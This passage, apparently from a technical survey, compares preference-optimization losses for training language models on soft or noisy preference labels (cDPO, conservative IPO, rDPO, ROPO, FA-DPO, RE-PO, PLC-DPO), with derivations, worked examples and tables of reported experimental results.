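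Similarly, p̂ = 0.5 gives a target of m = 0, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes cDPO as balancing the two likelihoods in this case, but that is true only if they were already balanced under the reference model.

As with DPO, the winner can become less likely during training, since a finite target limits only the margin. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *C2-DPO*. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem that penalizes movement away from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as one inside it, the optimal policy for this version gives the response inside at most 37% of its reference probability. They argue that cDPO and IPO share the problem, since their losses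 also depend only on responses in the dataset.

When p̂ comes from a reward model as σ(s₁ − s₂), the optimum is m = s₁ − s₂. This makes cDPO one of the reward-aware losses that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) bring into a single framework.

### One smoothing rate for every pair

The name cDPO also refers to a method that doesn't use judge confidence. Label smoothing, a standard technique in classification, replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, with applying it to DPO under this name in a 2023 note. The loss is the one above with p̂ = 1 − ε for every recorded winner. At ε = 0.1, every pair has a target of m = 2.20, or a log-ratio gap of 22 at β = 0.1. Uniform smoothing limits the margins but gives pairs with a slight preference the same target as pairs with a strong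 one.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the loss from a model of labeling errors. If labels flip with probability ε, the recorded verdict has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. cDPO instead averages the negative logarithms of σ(m) and σ(−m), using the same weights, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss.

The exact loss keeps falling toward −log(1 − ε) as m grows, so it has no finite optimum. cDPO has a finite target only because it replaces that loss with a bound. The two also weight pairs differently when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. At m = −5 and ε = 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.89 under cDPO but only 0.05 under the exact loss, which in effect treats the label as a probable error. This difference may partly explain why Chowdhury and colleagues found cDPO less robust to deliberately flipped labels than their own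 correction, rDPO.

Smoothing can also lower the target twice for the same noise. Suppose everyone prefers the first response but one label in ten is wrong. The recorded labels already average 0.9 in its favor. Smoothing them with ε = 0.1 lowers the average to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which reduces the target margin from 2.20 to 1.52.

Per-pair probabilities can lead to the same error. Suppose a judge gives the first response a 0.8 probability of being preferred, and a human rater then labels the pair. A developer might assign 0.8 to whichever response the rater chose. If 80% of raters do prefer the first response, its average target is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 instead of 0.8. The developer should assign 0.8 to the first response regardless of the rater's choice.

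Current training libraries offer uniform smoothing at most. The DPO losses in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, and EasyDeL, a smaller library, each take a single smoothing value for all pairs. In version 0.9.4 of TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, users could get cDPO by setting `label_smoothing` between 0 and 0.5, according to the documentation page *DPO Trainer*. The Hugging Face guide for version 1.10.0 and later development code describes the setting only for robust DPO and another loss called EXO, and it does not list cDPO. The old setting may therefore have no effect after an upgrade. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* lists no smoothing setting.

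The standard data formats have no field for p̂ either. TRL's format has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and NVIDIA's has two responses ranked 0 and 1. To use per-pair labels in TRL, a developer can subclass the trainer and override its `compute_loss` method, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends for changing the training objective. The code that assembles batches must then include p̂ with each pair, and the developer must make sure the trainer doesn't discard the extra column.

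Repeating pairs also gives the same average gradient, without new code. Four copies with the first response as the winner and one with the second match p̂ = 0.8, but use five times the training compute. A label of 0.55 takes 20 copies, 11 one way and 9 the other.

### Sampled labels and thresholded labels

Repetition works because a soft label is an average of hard ones. If a developer draws each pair's winner at random, choosing the first response with probability p̂, the pair's weight is 1 − σ(m) when the first response wins and −σ(m) when it loses. The average is p̂ − σ(m), which is the cDPO weight. Using the soft label directly keeps this average and removes only the variance from random draws, which is p̂(1 − p̂).

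Thresholding, the other way to make a hard label, always declares the first response the winner when p̂ is above 0.5. Here are the weights for p̂ = 0.8 at two margins:

| Label | Weight at m = 0 | Average | Standard deviation | Average at m = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Thresholded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Larger batches average out more of the noise from sampled labels. If 128 such pairs all push the policy in the same direction, the standard deviation of their average weight is 0.035, which is small enough that sampled and soft labels train the policy in almost the same way. With thresholded labels, however, the average weight stays at 0.5 regardless of batch size.

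The difference between sampling and thresholding labels matters most for weak preferences. If the judge gives the longer answer p̂ = 0.55 in each of 1,000 similar pairs, sampling labels the longer answer the winner in about 550 of them, while thresholding does so in all 1,000. The policy cannot learn from the thresholded labels that the preference was slight.

Sampled and thresholded hard labels are both common. When p̂ represents a share of people, using one randomly chosen rater per pair gives sampled labels. A judge that always outputs its more likely verdict gives thresholded labels. Two datasets with hard labels can therefore be quite different baselines for testing soft labels.

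The equivalence between soft and sampled labels is limited in offline training, because each sampled label is normally drawn once and reused on every pass. With enough passes, the policy can fit each draw, including the fifth of the pairs at p̂ = 0.8 where the less likely response won. Soft labels avoid this, as would drawing new labels for every pass. The advantage of soft labels should therefore be greatest on small datasets with many passes, and small in runs like the one by Khorasani and colleagues that covered about half the data once.

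This explains much of the disagreement over whether soft labels help. Comparing soft labels with sampled labels mostly measures the benefit of less noise. Thresholding also changes the training target, so the result of a comparison with thresholded labels depends on whether the evaluation measures how closely the model matches p̂ or only whether it chooses the more likely side.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a classification study, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compares small classifiers trained on top of frozen models using either the full distribution of annotators' labels or the majority vote, which is a thresholded label. Each comparison uses ten random seeds. A lower KL divergence means predictions closer to the annotators' distribution.

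| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL, majority | KL, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (language inference) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset (images) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators on all three datasets but clearly improved accuracy on only one. They reduced KL divergence by 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%, although Singh and colleagues report an average of 32%. Singh and colleagues also found that validation loss started rising earlier with majority labels than with soft labels, a sign of overfitting.

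*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares cDPO with DPO trained on thresholded binary labels, which always name the judge's preferred response as the winner. The weak text that cDPO generated in this comparison is therefore evidence about its training target rather than about the benefit of less label noise.

### A target that stays bounded

cDPO's target grows without limit as p̂ approaches 1. This is a practical problem with judges that reason before answering, because their verdict probabilities can be almost exactly 1. When β = 0.1, a label of 0.99999 puts the target log-ratio gap at 115, so for most training runs it is effectively a hard label.

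Conservative IPO avoids this by adapting IPO's squared loss, whose target for the log-ratio gap is 1/(2β). If the second response had won, the target would be −1/(2β). Averaging the two squared losses in the proportions p̂ and 1 − p̂ gives a minimum at

(2p̂ − 1)/(2β),

which never exceeds 1/(2β). As with cDPO, labels sampled from p̂ would give the same gradient on average.

The two methods' values of β are not on the same scale. Near p̂ = 0.5, the cDPO target is about four times the IPO target for the same β, so a fair comparison gives IPO a quarter of the β. These are the target log-ratio gaps:

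| p̂ | cDPO, β = 0.1 | Conservative IPO, β = 0.1 | Conservative IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.99999 | 115 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With the scales matched, the cDPO and IPO targets are nearly equal for judge probabilities up to 0.8 and then diverge. If an overconfident judge reports 0.99999 instead of 0.95, the cDPO target nearly quadruples, while the IPO target rises by only 11%. The drawback is that the IPO targets for these two labels are just as close when the judge is right about the difference.

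The gradient of IPO's squared loss also grows in proportion to a pair's distance from its target, whereas a cDPO weight never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A few badly mislabelled pairs could therefore have more influence under IPO, even though its targets are bounded.

TRL 0.9.4 averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response for IPO but sums them for DPO. With averaging, a target gap of 3 applies per token, which is equivalent to a summed gap of 600 for two responses of 200 tokens each. A developer who copies β from one loss or library to another may therefore end up with a very different target.

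### Soft labels without a judge

A developer who has only hard labels can still get soft ones from the model being trained. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) does this for reward models, not for DPO. Its opening example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, minimizing the standard loss gives it an infinite reward, and a policy trained to maximize reward will choose it.

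Their method updates the labels as well as the model. After each pass through the data, every label becomes

(1 − λ) × old label + λ × the model's predicted probability.

The language-model experiments used λ = 0.7. If a pair has a label of 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model predicts 0.65 after the next pass, the label becomes 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67.

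In the three-option problem, the model learns the frequently compared pair quickly, before its labels have moved much, and the reward gap settles near the observed frequency. The model learns the pair with one comparison slowly, so the label drifts toward 0.5 first and the lucky win has little effect. But Zhu and colleagues prove that the drift stops only when the reward gap is zero and the label is 0.5, so unlimited training would erase everything the model had learned. The method therefore includes a choice of when to stop. In their experiments, they restored the checkpoint that performed best on validation data after each pass.

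The experiments on iterative data smoothing tested reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true preferences, and its Bradley-Terry probabilities were used to label the pairs. Test loss began to rise after one or two passes with standard training, but kept falling with iterative data smoothing. Policies trained by reinforcement learning against the smoothed reward models also kept improving on the 6-billion-parameter model's scores, while policies trained against the standard ones eventually declined.

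This is good evidence that soft labels reduce overfitting, but weaker evidence about judge confidence. The updated labels contain only information from the original verdicts and whatever the model has generalized from them. A judge's probability is a separate opinion on each pair, which can be better or worse.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, applied a related idea to DPO. They first ask how much to smooth a single hard label when the first response truly wins with probability q. With no smoothing, the gradient is right on average but noisy. With ε = 0.5 it has no noise, and no information either. The squared error is lowest at

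ε = 2q(1 − q).

For q = 0.8 this gives ε = 0.32, so the observed winner should get a label of 0.68. That is lower than 0.8 because the observed winner is sometimes the wrong response.

A developer who knew q would not need this formula, since training directly on q gives a gradient with no bias or label noise. Huang and colleagues knew the true probabilities in a test on simulated data, and smoothing with them gave a lower average test loss than unsmoothed hard labels. They did not train on the probabilities directly, which should have lowered the loss further.

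The formula also treats each pair in isolation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is hard to extend to larger batches. This is because averaging over a batch reduces noise but not bias. For 128 pairs that all have q = 0.8 and gradients in the same direction, the best ε falls from 0.32 to about 0.007. Gradients in a real batch point in partly different directions, so the best ε lies somewhere between these two values.

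Since q is unknown in practice, the method estimates ε by comparing the policy's predictions with the labels during training. It groups pairs by the policy's confidence and measures how often the labels in each group disagree with the policy's choice. If 30% of labels disagree among pairs where the policy's confidence is between 0.7 and 0.8, those pairs get ε = 0.3. A prior value stabilizes the early estimates. The method needs no judge probabilities and almost no extra computation, because training already produces the policy's predictions.

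But it does smooth labels that are already noisy. Huang and colleagues show that when people prefer the first response with probability q above 0.5, training settles at a probability of 1 − 2q + 2q², the same double counting as before. A true preference of 0.8 becomes 0.68, and at β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap falls from 13.9 to 7.5. They present this caution as an advantage, and it may be one if the policy would otherwise overfit, but the resulting policy is not calibrated to human preferences.

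Huang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on data that included UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM both preferred their method's responses to those of the DPO baseline. On Zephyr-7B, the method also beat the baseline at each of three uniform smoothing rates, which supports letting ε vary between pairs. But UltraFeedback's verdicts come from comparing GPT-4's ratings, so they are closer to thresholded labels than to the random draws that the theory assumes.

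### Tests since 2024

More recent work mostly treats the problem as one of unreliable labels. *RE-PO* (2026) objects that standard methods treat every preference label as equally reliable, although annotators differ in expertise and effort. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze DPO, IPO and related losses under both mislabeling and uncertainty. They consider a finite number of training steps, which is closer to practice than theories about the loss at convergence.

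Few studies have directly tested a judge's per-pair probabilities as DPO targets. A controlled test would take the probabilities p̂ from a single judge and train three policies from the same starting model: one on p̂ itself, one on verdicts sampled from p̂, and one on thresholded verdicts. Comparing the first two policies would measure the value of removing label noise, and comparing the first and third would measure the effect of changing the target. The test would need no more judge calls than an ordinary cDPO run.

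## Correcting for wrong labels: robust DPO and per-pair flip rates

Label smoothing lowers the target for every pair because some labels may be wrong. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, also assumes that each label flips with a known probability ε below one half, but it raises the target.

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss, with m as the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. A correct label contributes ℓ(m). A flipped label contributes ℓ(−m), where m is still the margin of the truly better response. The aim is to find a combination aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m) that averages out to the clean loss ℓ(m) when labels flip. This requires

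(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives the rDPO loss:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, a is 4/3 and b is −1/3. If four of five similar pairs are labeled correctly and one label is flipped, the five pairs together contribute 4 × 4/3 − 1/3 = 5 copies of the loss in the true direction and 4 × (−1/3) + 4/3 = 0 in the wrong direction. On average, the gradient is the same as it would be with five clean labels, so the loss is unbiased at every value of m.

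Some later papers give the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. Readers can tell the two formulas apart by the sign of the second term, because cDPO adds the loss for the reversed label and rDPO subtracts it.

### A push that never fades

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss minus a bonus of ε/(1 − 2ε) per unit of margin. cDPO adds a penalty of ε per unit instead. The gradient weight of a pair under rDPO is therefore

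1 − σ(m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

These are the weights at ε = 0.2:

| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 | As m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

DPO also has no finite optimum on a hard label, but its gradient weight shrinks toward zero as the margin m grows. The rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so a single pair pushes the policy with almost the same weight at m = 20 as at m = 10, and the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.4 the minimum weight is 2, four times DPO's weight at the start of training. rDPO in effect replaces labels of 1 and 0 with values outside the range of probabilities, such as 1.33 and −0.33 at ε = 0.2, so the policy can never match them.

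The margin stops growing only if opposing labels on the same or similar pairs push back. If the first response wins a fraction q of the recorded comparisons, the average weight is zero at

σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The target is a valid probability only when the estimated flip rate ε is smaller than the share of the rarer label. With q = 0.7, an ε of 0.3 or more makes the target 1 or higher, and the margin again has no finite optimum. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore riskier than underestimating it.

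Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for other losses, including IPO. It behaves better with IPO because the corrected loss has a finite target even for a single hard label. IPO's squared loss pulls m toward 0.5, and the corrected loss, also squared, pulls m toward 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2.

At the start of training, m = 0 for every pair, so each rDPO weight is the DPO weight divided by 1 − 2ε. The rDPO gradients therefore have the same direction as the DPO gradients but are 1.67 times as large at ε = 0.2 and five times as large at ε = 0.4. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a comparison of the two methods would partly measure this difference in step size. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove most of the difference.

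### What the correction costs

An unbiased loss can still be noisy. The weights from a correct and a flipped label differ by 1 under DPO and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters grows by the same factor. For a policy with d parameters trained on n pairs, the error is of order

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n).

Matching DPO's accuracy on clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

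This result holds for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and it assumes the reference model's responses cover those features well. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove. The proof also assumes the policy's scores are bounded, which rules out the unlimited margins that rDPO encourages. It also assumes ε is known, but in practice developers have to choose it by validation.

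### Smoothing softens a label, correction sharpens it

Suppose the first response wins 70% of the recorded comparisons on some kind of pair, and the developer sets ε = 0.2.

| Method | Calculation | Target for σ(m) | Target m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Labels as recorded (DPO) | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correction (rDPO) | (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

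If 0.7 reflects human disagreement and every rater recorded their view correctly, the flip rate is zero and the right target is 0.7. Correction would then treat some minority votes as mistakes and overstate the majority. Smoothing would understate it, which does less harm if the aim is to avoid overruling the minority.

If the judge mislabels one pair in five, the correction is appropriate. A true share of 0.83 produces a recorded share of 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.70, and the formula reverses that calculation to recover 0.83. Smoothing moves the estimate further from 0.83 because it counts the same errors twice.

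There is still an argument for smoothing when a pair is considered alone. If all we know about two responses is that a judge with a 20% error rate picked the first, the probability that the first is better is 0.8. cDPO uses exactly this target, while rDPO treats the label as 1.33. Across many similar pairs, however, smoothing counts the judge's errors twice. If the first kind of response is always better, the judge picks it only 80% of the time, and smoothing those labels lowers the cDPO policy's preference for it to 0.68. rDPO's label values are wrong for every individual pair, but they average to the correct value of 1.

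Which method works better should thus depend on how much the policy generalizes. Correction should work better if the policy learns one simple rule from thousands of pairs, and smoothing should work better if it memorizes pairs one by one, because then nothing cancels rDPO's push on the flipped labels.

### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues' main test was of the second kind. The task was to continue IMDb movie reviews with a positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They generated four reviews for each opening with a fine-tuned GPT-2 large and kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 training pairs. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4 and trained for 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step.

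| Method | Mean reward, step 200 | Mean reward, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation of the DPO rewards at step 1,000 was 0.32, about what one would see if one review in eight were negative and the rest positive. With rDPO almost every review was positive, as with clean labels. In an RLHF test, where a reward model was trained on the noisy labels and a policy was then optimized against it, the mean reward was 0.94 with correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither, so smoothing did help there.

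These conditions suit rDPO well. The flips were random, the flip rate was known, and the true preference was never split between the two responses. The best policy under such preferences has unlimited margins, and a reward that measures only sentiment does not penalize a policy for drifting far from the reference model in other ways.

The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without added noise. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found 0.1 best, and then used the same value for cDPO. The figures are improvements over the starting model in win rate against the dataset's preferred responses.

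| Policy | AI judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO's advantage over DPO is much smaller here. It also had its flip rate tuned on part of the test set, while cDPO did not.

### Later tests with injected flips

Three later papers compared the same losses on larger models. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) flipped labels at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made the flips depend on features of the pair, such as response length. The table shows win rates when 40% of the labels are flipped, with ties counted as half a win. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, HH is Anthropic's dataset, and HH Golden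 is a version of HH in which the preferred responses are better.

| Study | Policy and data | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Random | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Random | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Random | 50 | 42.6 | 70.6 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, HH | Random | 50 | 45.4 | 61.1 |
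| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Patterned | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH Golden | Patterned | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Patterned | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Patterned | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the opponents differ between rows. For Qu and colleagues, the opponent is the DPO policy itself, so DPO scores 50.

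Qu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. rDPO beat DPO in every comparison, winning between 41% and 54% of prompts and losing between 11% and 19%. cDPO did worse than DPO, winning between 11% and 19% and losing between 22% and 39%. They trained with Adam, so rDPO's larger gradients probably explain little of its advantage.

The losses' different targets explain more of the results. If everyone prefers the first response and 40% of labels flip, DPO aims for σ(m) = 0.6, a margin of 0.41. cDPO with smoothing set to the true flip rate lowers the target to 0.52, a margin of 0.08, so its policy hardly moves from the reference model. rDPO restores the clean target of 1. But a lower β would also let the DPO and cDPO policies move further for the same margin, and Qu and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout. A fairer comparison would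 tune β separately for each loss.

Correcting for label errors that aren't there lowers scores slightly. With no added flips, rDPO scored 0.6 to 3.6 points below DPO on all six combinations of model and dataset that Liang and colleagues tested. At 20% flips, it scored lower than DPO on three and higher on the other three.

Patterned flips break the assumption that makes rDPO unbiased. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a simulated noise model gave that pair a flip probability above 0.8, so some kinds of pair were always flipped and others never. A uniform ε of 0.4 cannot correct for this, because the pairs that are always flipped have no correct labels to offset the wrong ones. On those pairs, rDPO initially pushes the policy in the wrong direction five times as hard as DPO does. On UltraFeedback, the Pythia policy's implicit reward was higher for the truly preferred response only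 47.7% of the time under rDPO, below both DPO (51.9%) and chance.

AI judges also make systematic errors. A judge that favors longer answers is wrong mostly on pairs where the shorter answer is better, so a single flip rate measured over the whole dataset would describe few of its labels well.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, estimates a separate flip probability ε for every pair. A logistic regression predicts it from the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. For each quantity the regression uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. The policy then trains on the exact loss for flipped labels, which cDPO replaces with an upper bound:

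−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Training first fits the flip model, using what the policy learns early on, and then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was at least 96.8% with this warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it.

The gradient of this loss has a simple interpretation. Let w be the probability that the recorded label is correct, given both the flip rate and the policy's current margin. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of w are

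m + log((1 − ε)/ε),

and the weight of the pair is w − σ(m). This is the cDPO weight with w as the soft label, recomputed at every step. At ε = 0.2 and m = 0, w is 0.8 and the weight is 0.3, the same as for cDPO. At m = −3, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label, w falls to 0.17 and the weight to 0.12, compared with 0.95 for DPO. If ε is above 0.5, the weight is negative and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

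With 40% patterned flips, FA-DPO raised the Pythia policy's accuracy on UltraFeedback to 70.8% and its win rate to 69.8%. The next-best method's win rate was 67.3%. The gains were much larger on HH Golden, where the win rate was 78.6%, compared with 54.1% for rDPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

A logistic model generated the flips in these tests from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, although Xu and colleagues limited FA-DPO to the length features to make the match imperfect. FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher at 40% flips than at 10% (70.8% against 67.2%), which suggests that the pattern was easy to learn, and real errors may be harder. Because the features also do not depend on which response won, the regression can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that only the labels favoring the longer answer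 are unreliable.

*RE-PO* estimates w with expectation-maximization, a standard iterative procedure. Each iteration uses the current model to compute the probability that each label is correct, then updates the model using those probabilities as weights. *RE-PO* also estimates how reliable each annotator is. With a single judge, it estimates only one reliability, so w differs between pairs only because the policy's margins differ. With a panel, it could estimate a separate reliability for each judge.

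The method applies to DPO, IPO and two related losses, and it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions, by up to 7.0% over the standard versions. It provably recovers the true reliability of annotators if the model is perfectly calibrated. That is a strong condition, because the labels alone cannot separate divided preferences from errors, so the method has to rely on the model's own probabilities to distinguish them.

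### Reducing the influence of contradicted labels

ROPO doesn't estimate a flip rate. It adds a second term, σ(−m), to the DPO loss and gives it α times the weight of the DPO term, with α = 14 in Liang and colleagues' work. The new term's gradient has magnitude σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest at m = 0 and shrinks toward zero on either side, so a label that the policy strongly contradicts loses influence. With the whole loss scaled so that its largest weight is 1, a pair has a weight of 1.00 at m = 0, 0.39 at m = −3 and 0.17 at m = 3.

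The added term tolerates noise without needing a value for ε, because random flips change the size of its average slope but not its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. However, it ignores the strength of a preference. If 51% of people prefer the first response, its optimum is σ(m) = 1, the same as if everyone did. Liang and colleagues keep a small amount of the DPO loss partly for this reason, noting that its softer probabilities may protect minority views.

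ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and retrains on the rest. The DPO loss is a poor way to identify flipped pairs. With a 30% flip rate and true preferences of 60%, Liang and colleagues calculate that the loss is sure to be higher for a flipped pair than for a correct one only when the policy's probabilities are within four percentage points of their optimum. On TL;DR, about 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 60% of those with the highest ROPO loss.

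For each dropped prompt, ROPO generates new responses from the policy and adds a pair with an original response as preferred and a new one as rejected. Because of this step, the full method is no longer offline.

With 40% of the preference labels randomly flipped, ROPO had a win rate of 87.7% on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, against 82.7% for DPO and 83.2% for rDPO. The new loss term accounted for 3.7 points of the gain over DPO and filtering for another 1.7, while generating new responses lowered the score by 0.4 points. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe filtering as the most effective part. On TL;DR the gain was far larger, 75.8% against 49.6% for DPO. But ROPO was already 16 points ahead there without added flips, so handling injected noise can't explain its whole advantage.

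Qu and colleagues train a small network to set each pair's weight from the policy's implicit rewards. Without clean labels, the network learns weights that make the policy prefer the same response after the prompt is machine-translated from English into Chinese and back. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

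The method beat DPO on 41% to 74% of prompts. But a fixed weight of σ(m), which needs no extra network, did nearly as well in several settings and slightly better on TL;DR at 30% flips, where it beat DPO on 61.5% of prompts and the learned weights did so on 61.1%. If training treats the fixed weight as a constant within each step, the weighted loss has the same gradient as ROPO's added term, σ(m)σ(−m). Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to labels that the policy contradicts.

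### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

When neither response in a pair is better, neither the recorded label nor its reverse is a good target. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) distinguishes clean, flipped and tied pairs. It standardizes each margin into a score z by subtracting the running average and dividing by the running standard deviation. A high z counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low z that it is flipped, and a z near zero that the pair is tied. A softmax turns this evidence into a weight for each state, and the three weights sum to one.

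The weights then mix three losses. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flipped loss is DPO with the winner and loser swapped, and the tied loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin toward zero. If no state has a clearly larger weight, the pair keeps its ordinary DPO loss. The first 7% of training also uses ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues compared the method with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its average win rate was 60.5%. ROPO averaged 46.7% and RE-PO 49.2%, both below the 50% that would match DPO. ROPO's win rate ranged from 59.6% on UltraFeedback to 34.6% on Nectar, a comparatively clean dataset. rDPO came second with 55.5%, but Cho and colleagues cite a paper about response length for that baseline, so it may not be the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues.

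PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew with label noise. On Nectar, its win rate against DPO was 50.0% with the original labels and 72.3% after 30% of them were flipped. Reversing labels was the most important part of the sorting. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%.

The tied state rarely has much weight. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, its average weight was 0.081 when the annotators agreed and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. The difference is in the right direction but small. If the three states start with equal weights, the tied state can never have the largest weight, because any nonzero z favors either the clean or the flipped state.

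Standardizing the margin can also make a pair look flipped just because the policy has learned it less well than the average pair. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, all on hard pairs, the flipped state had the largest weight on 26% of the data. The pairs that were actually flipped had a lower average flip weight than the rest (0.07 against 0.28). The method did better when the flips were random. At a 20% random flip rate, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

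### Could a judge's confidence replace the estimate?

ROPO, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO use the policy's own margins to estimate which labels are reliable. But the policy learned those margins from the same noisy labels, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. A judge's confidence comes from outside the training run and is available from the first step.

Cho and colleagues provide some evidence that the two contain similar information. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. When a pair it disagreed with was compared to a pair it agreed with, PLC-DPO gave the first a higher flip weight 78% of the time. A developer who already has the reward model's scores could use them directly.

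It would be a mistake to set ε = 1 − c for each pair in the rDPO loss, where c is the judge's confidence in its verdict, because the least certain labels would dominate training. At m = 0, a pair with c = 0.55 has a weight of 5, while a pair with c = 0.95 has a weight of 0.56. Dividing by 1 − 2ε changes the balance between pairs when ε varies, whereas a constant ε only rescales the whole loss.

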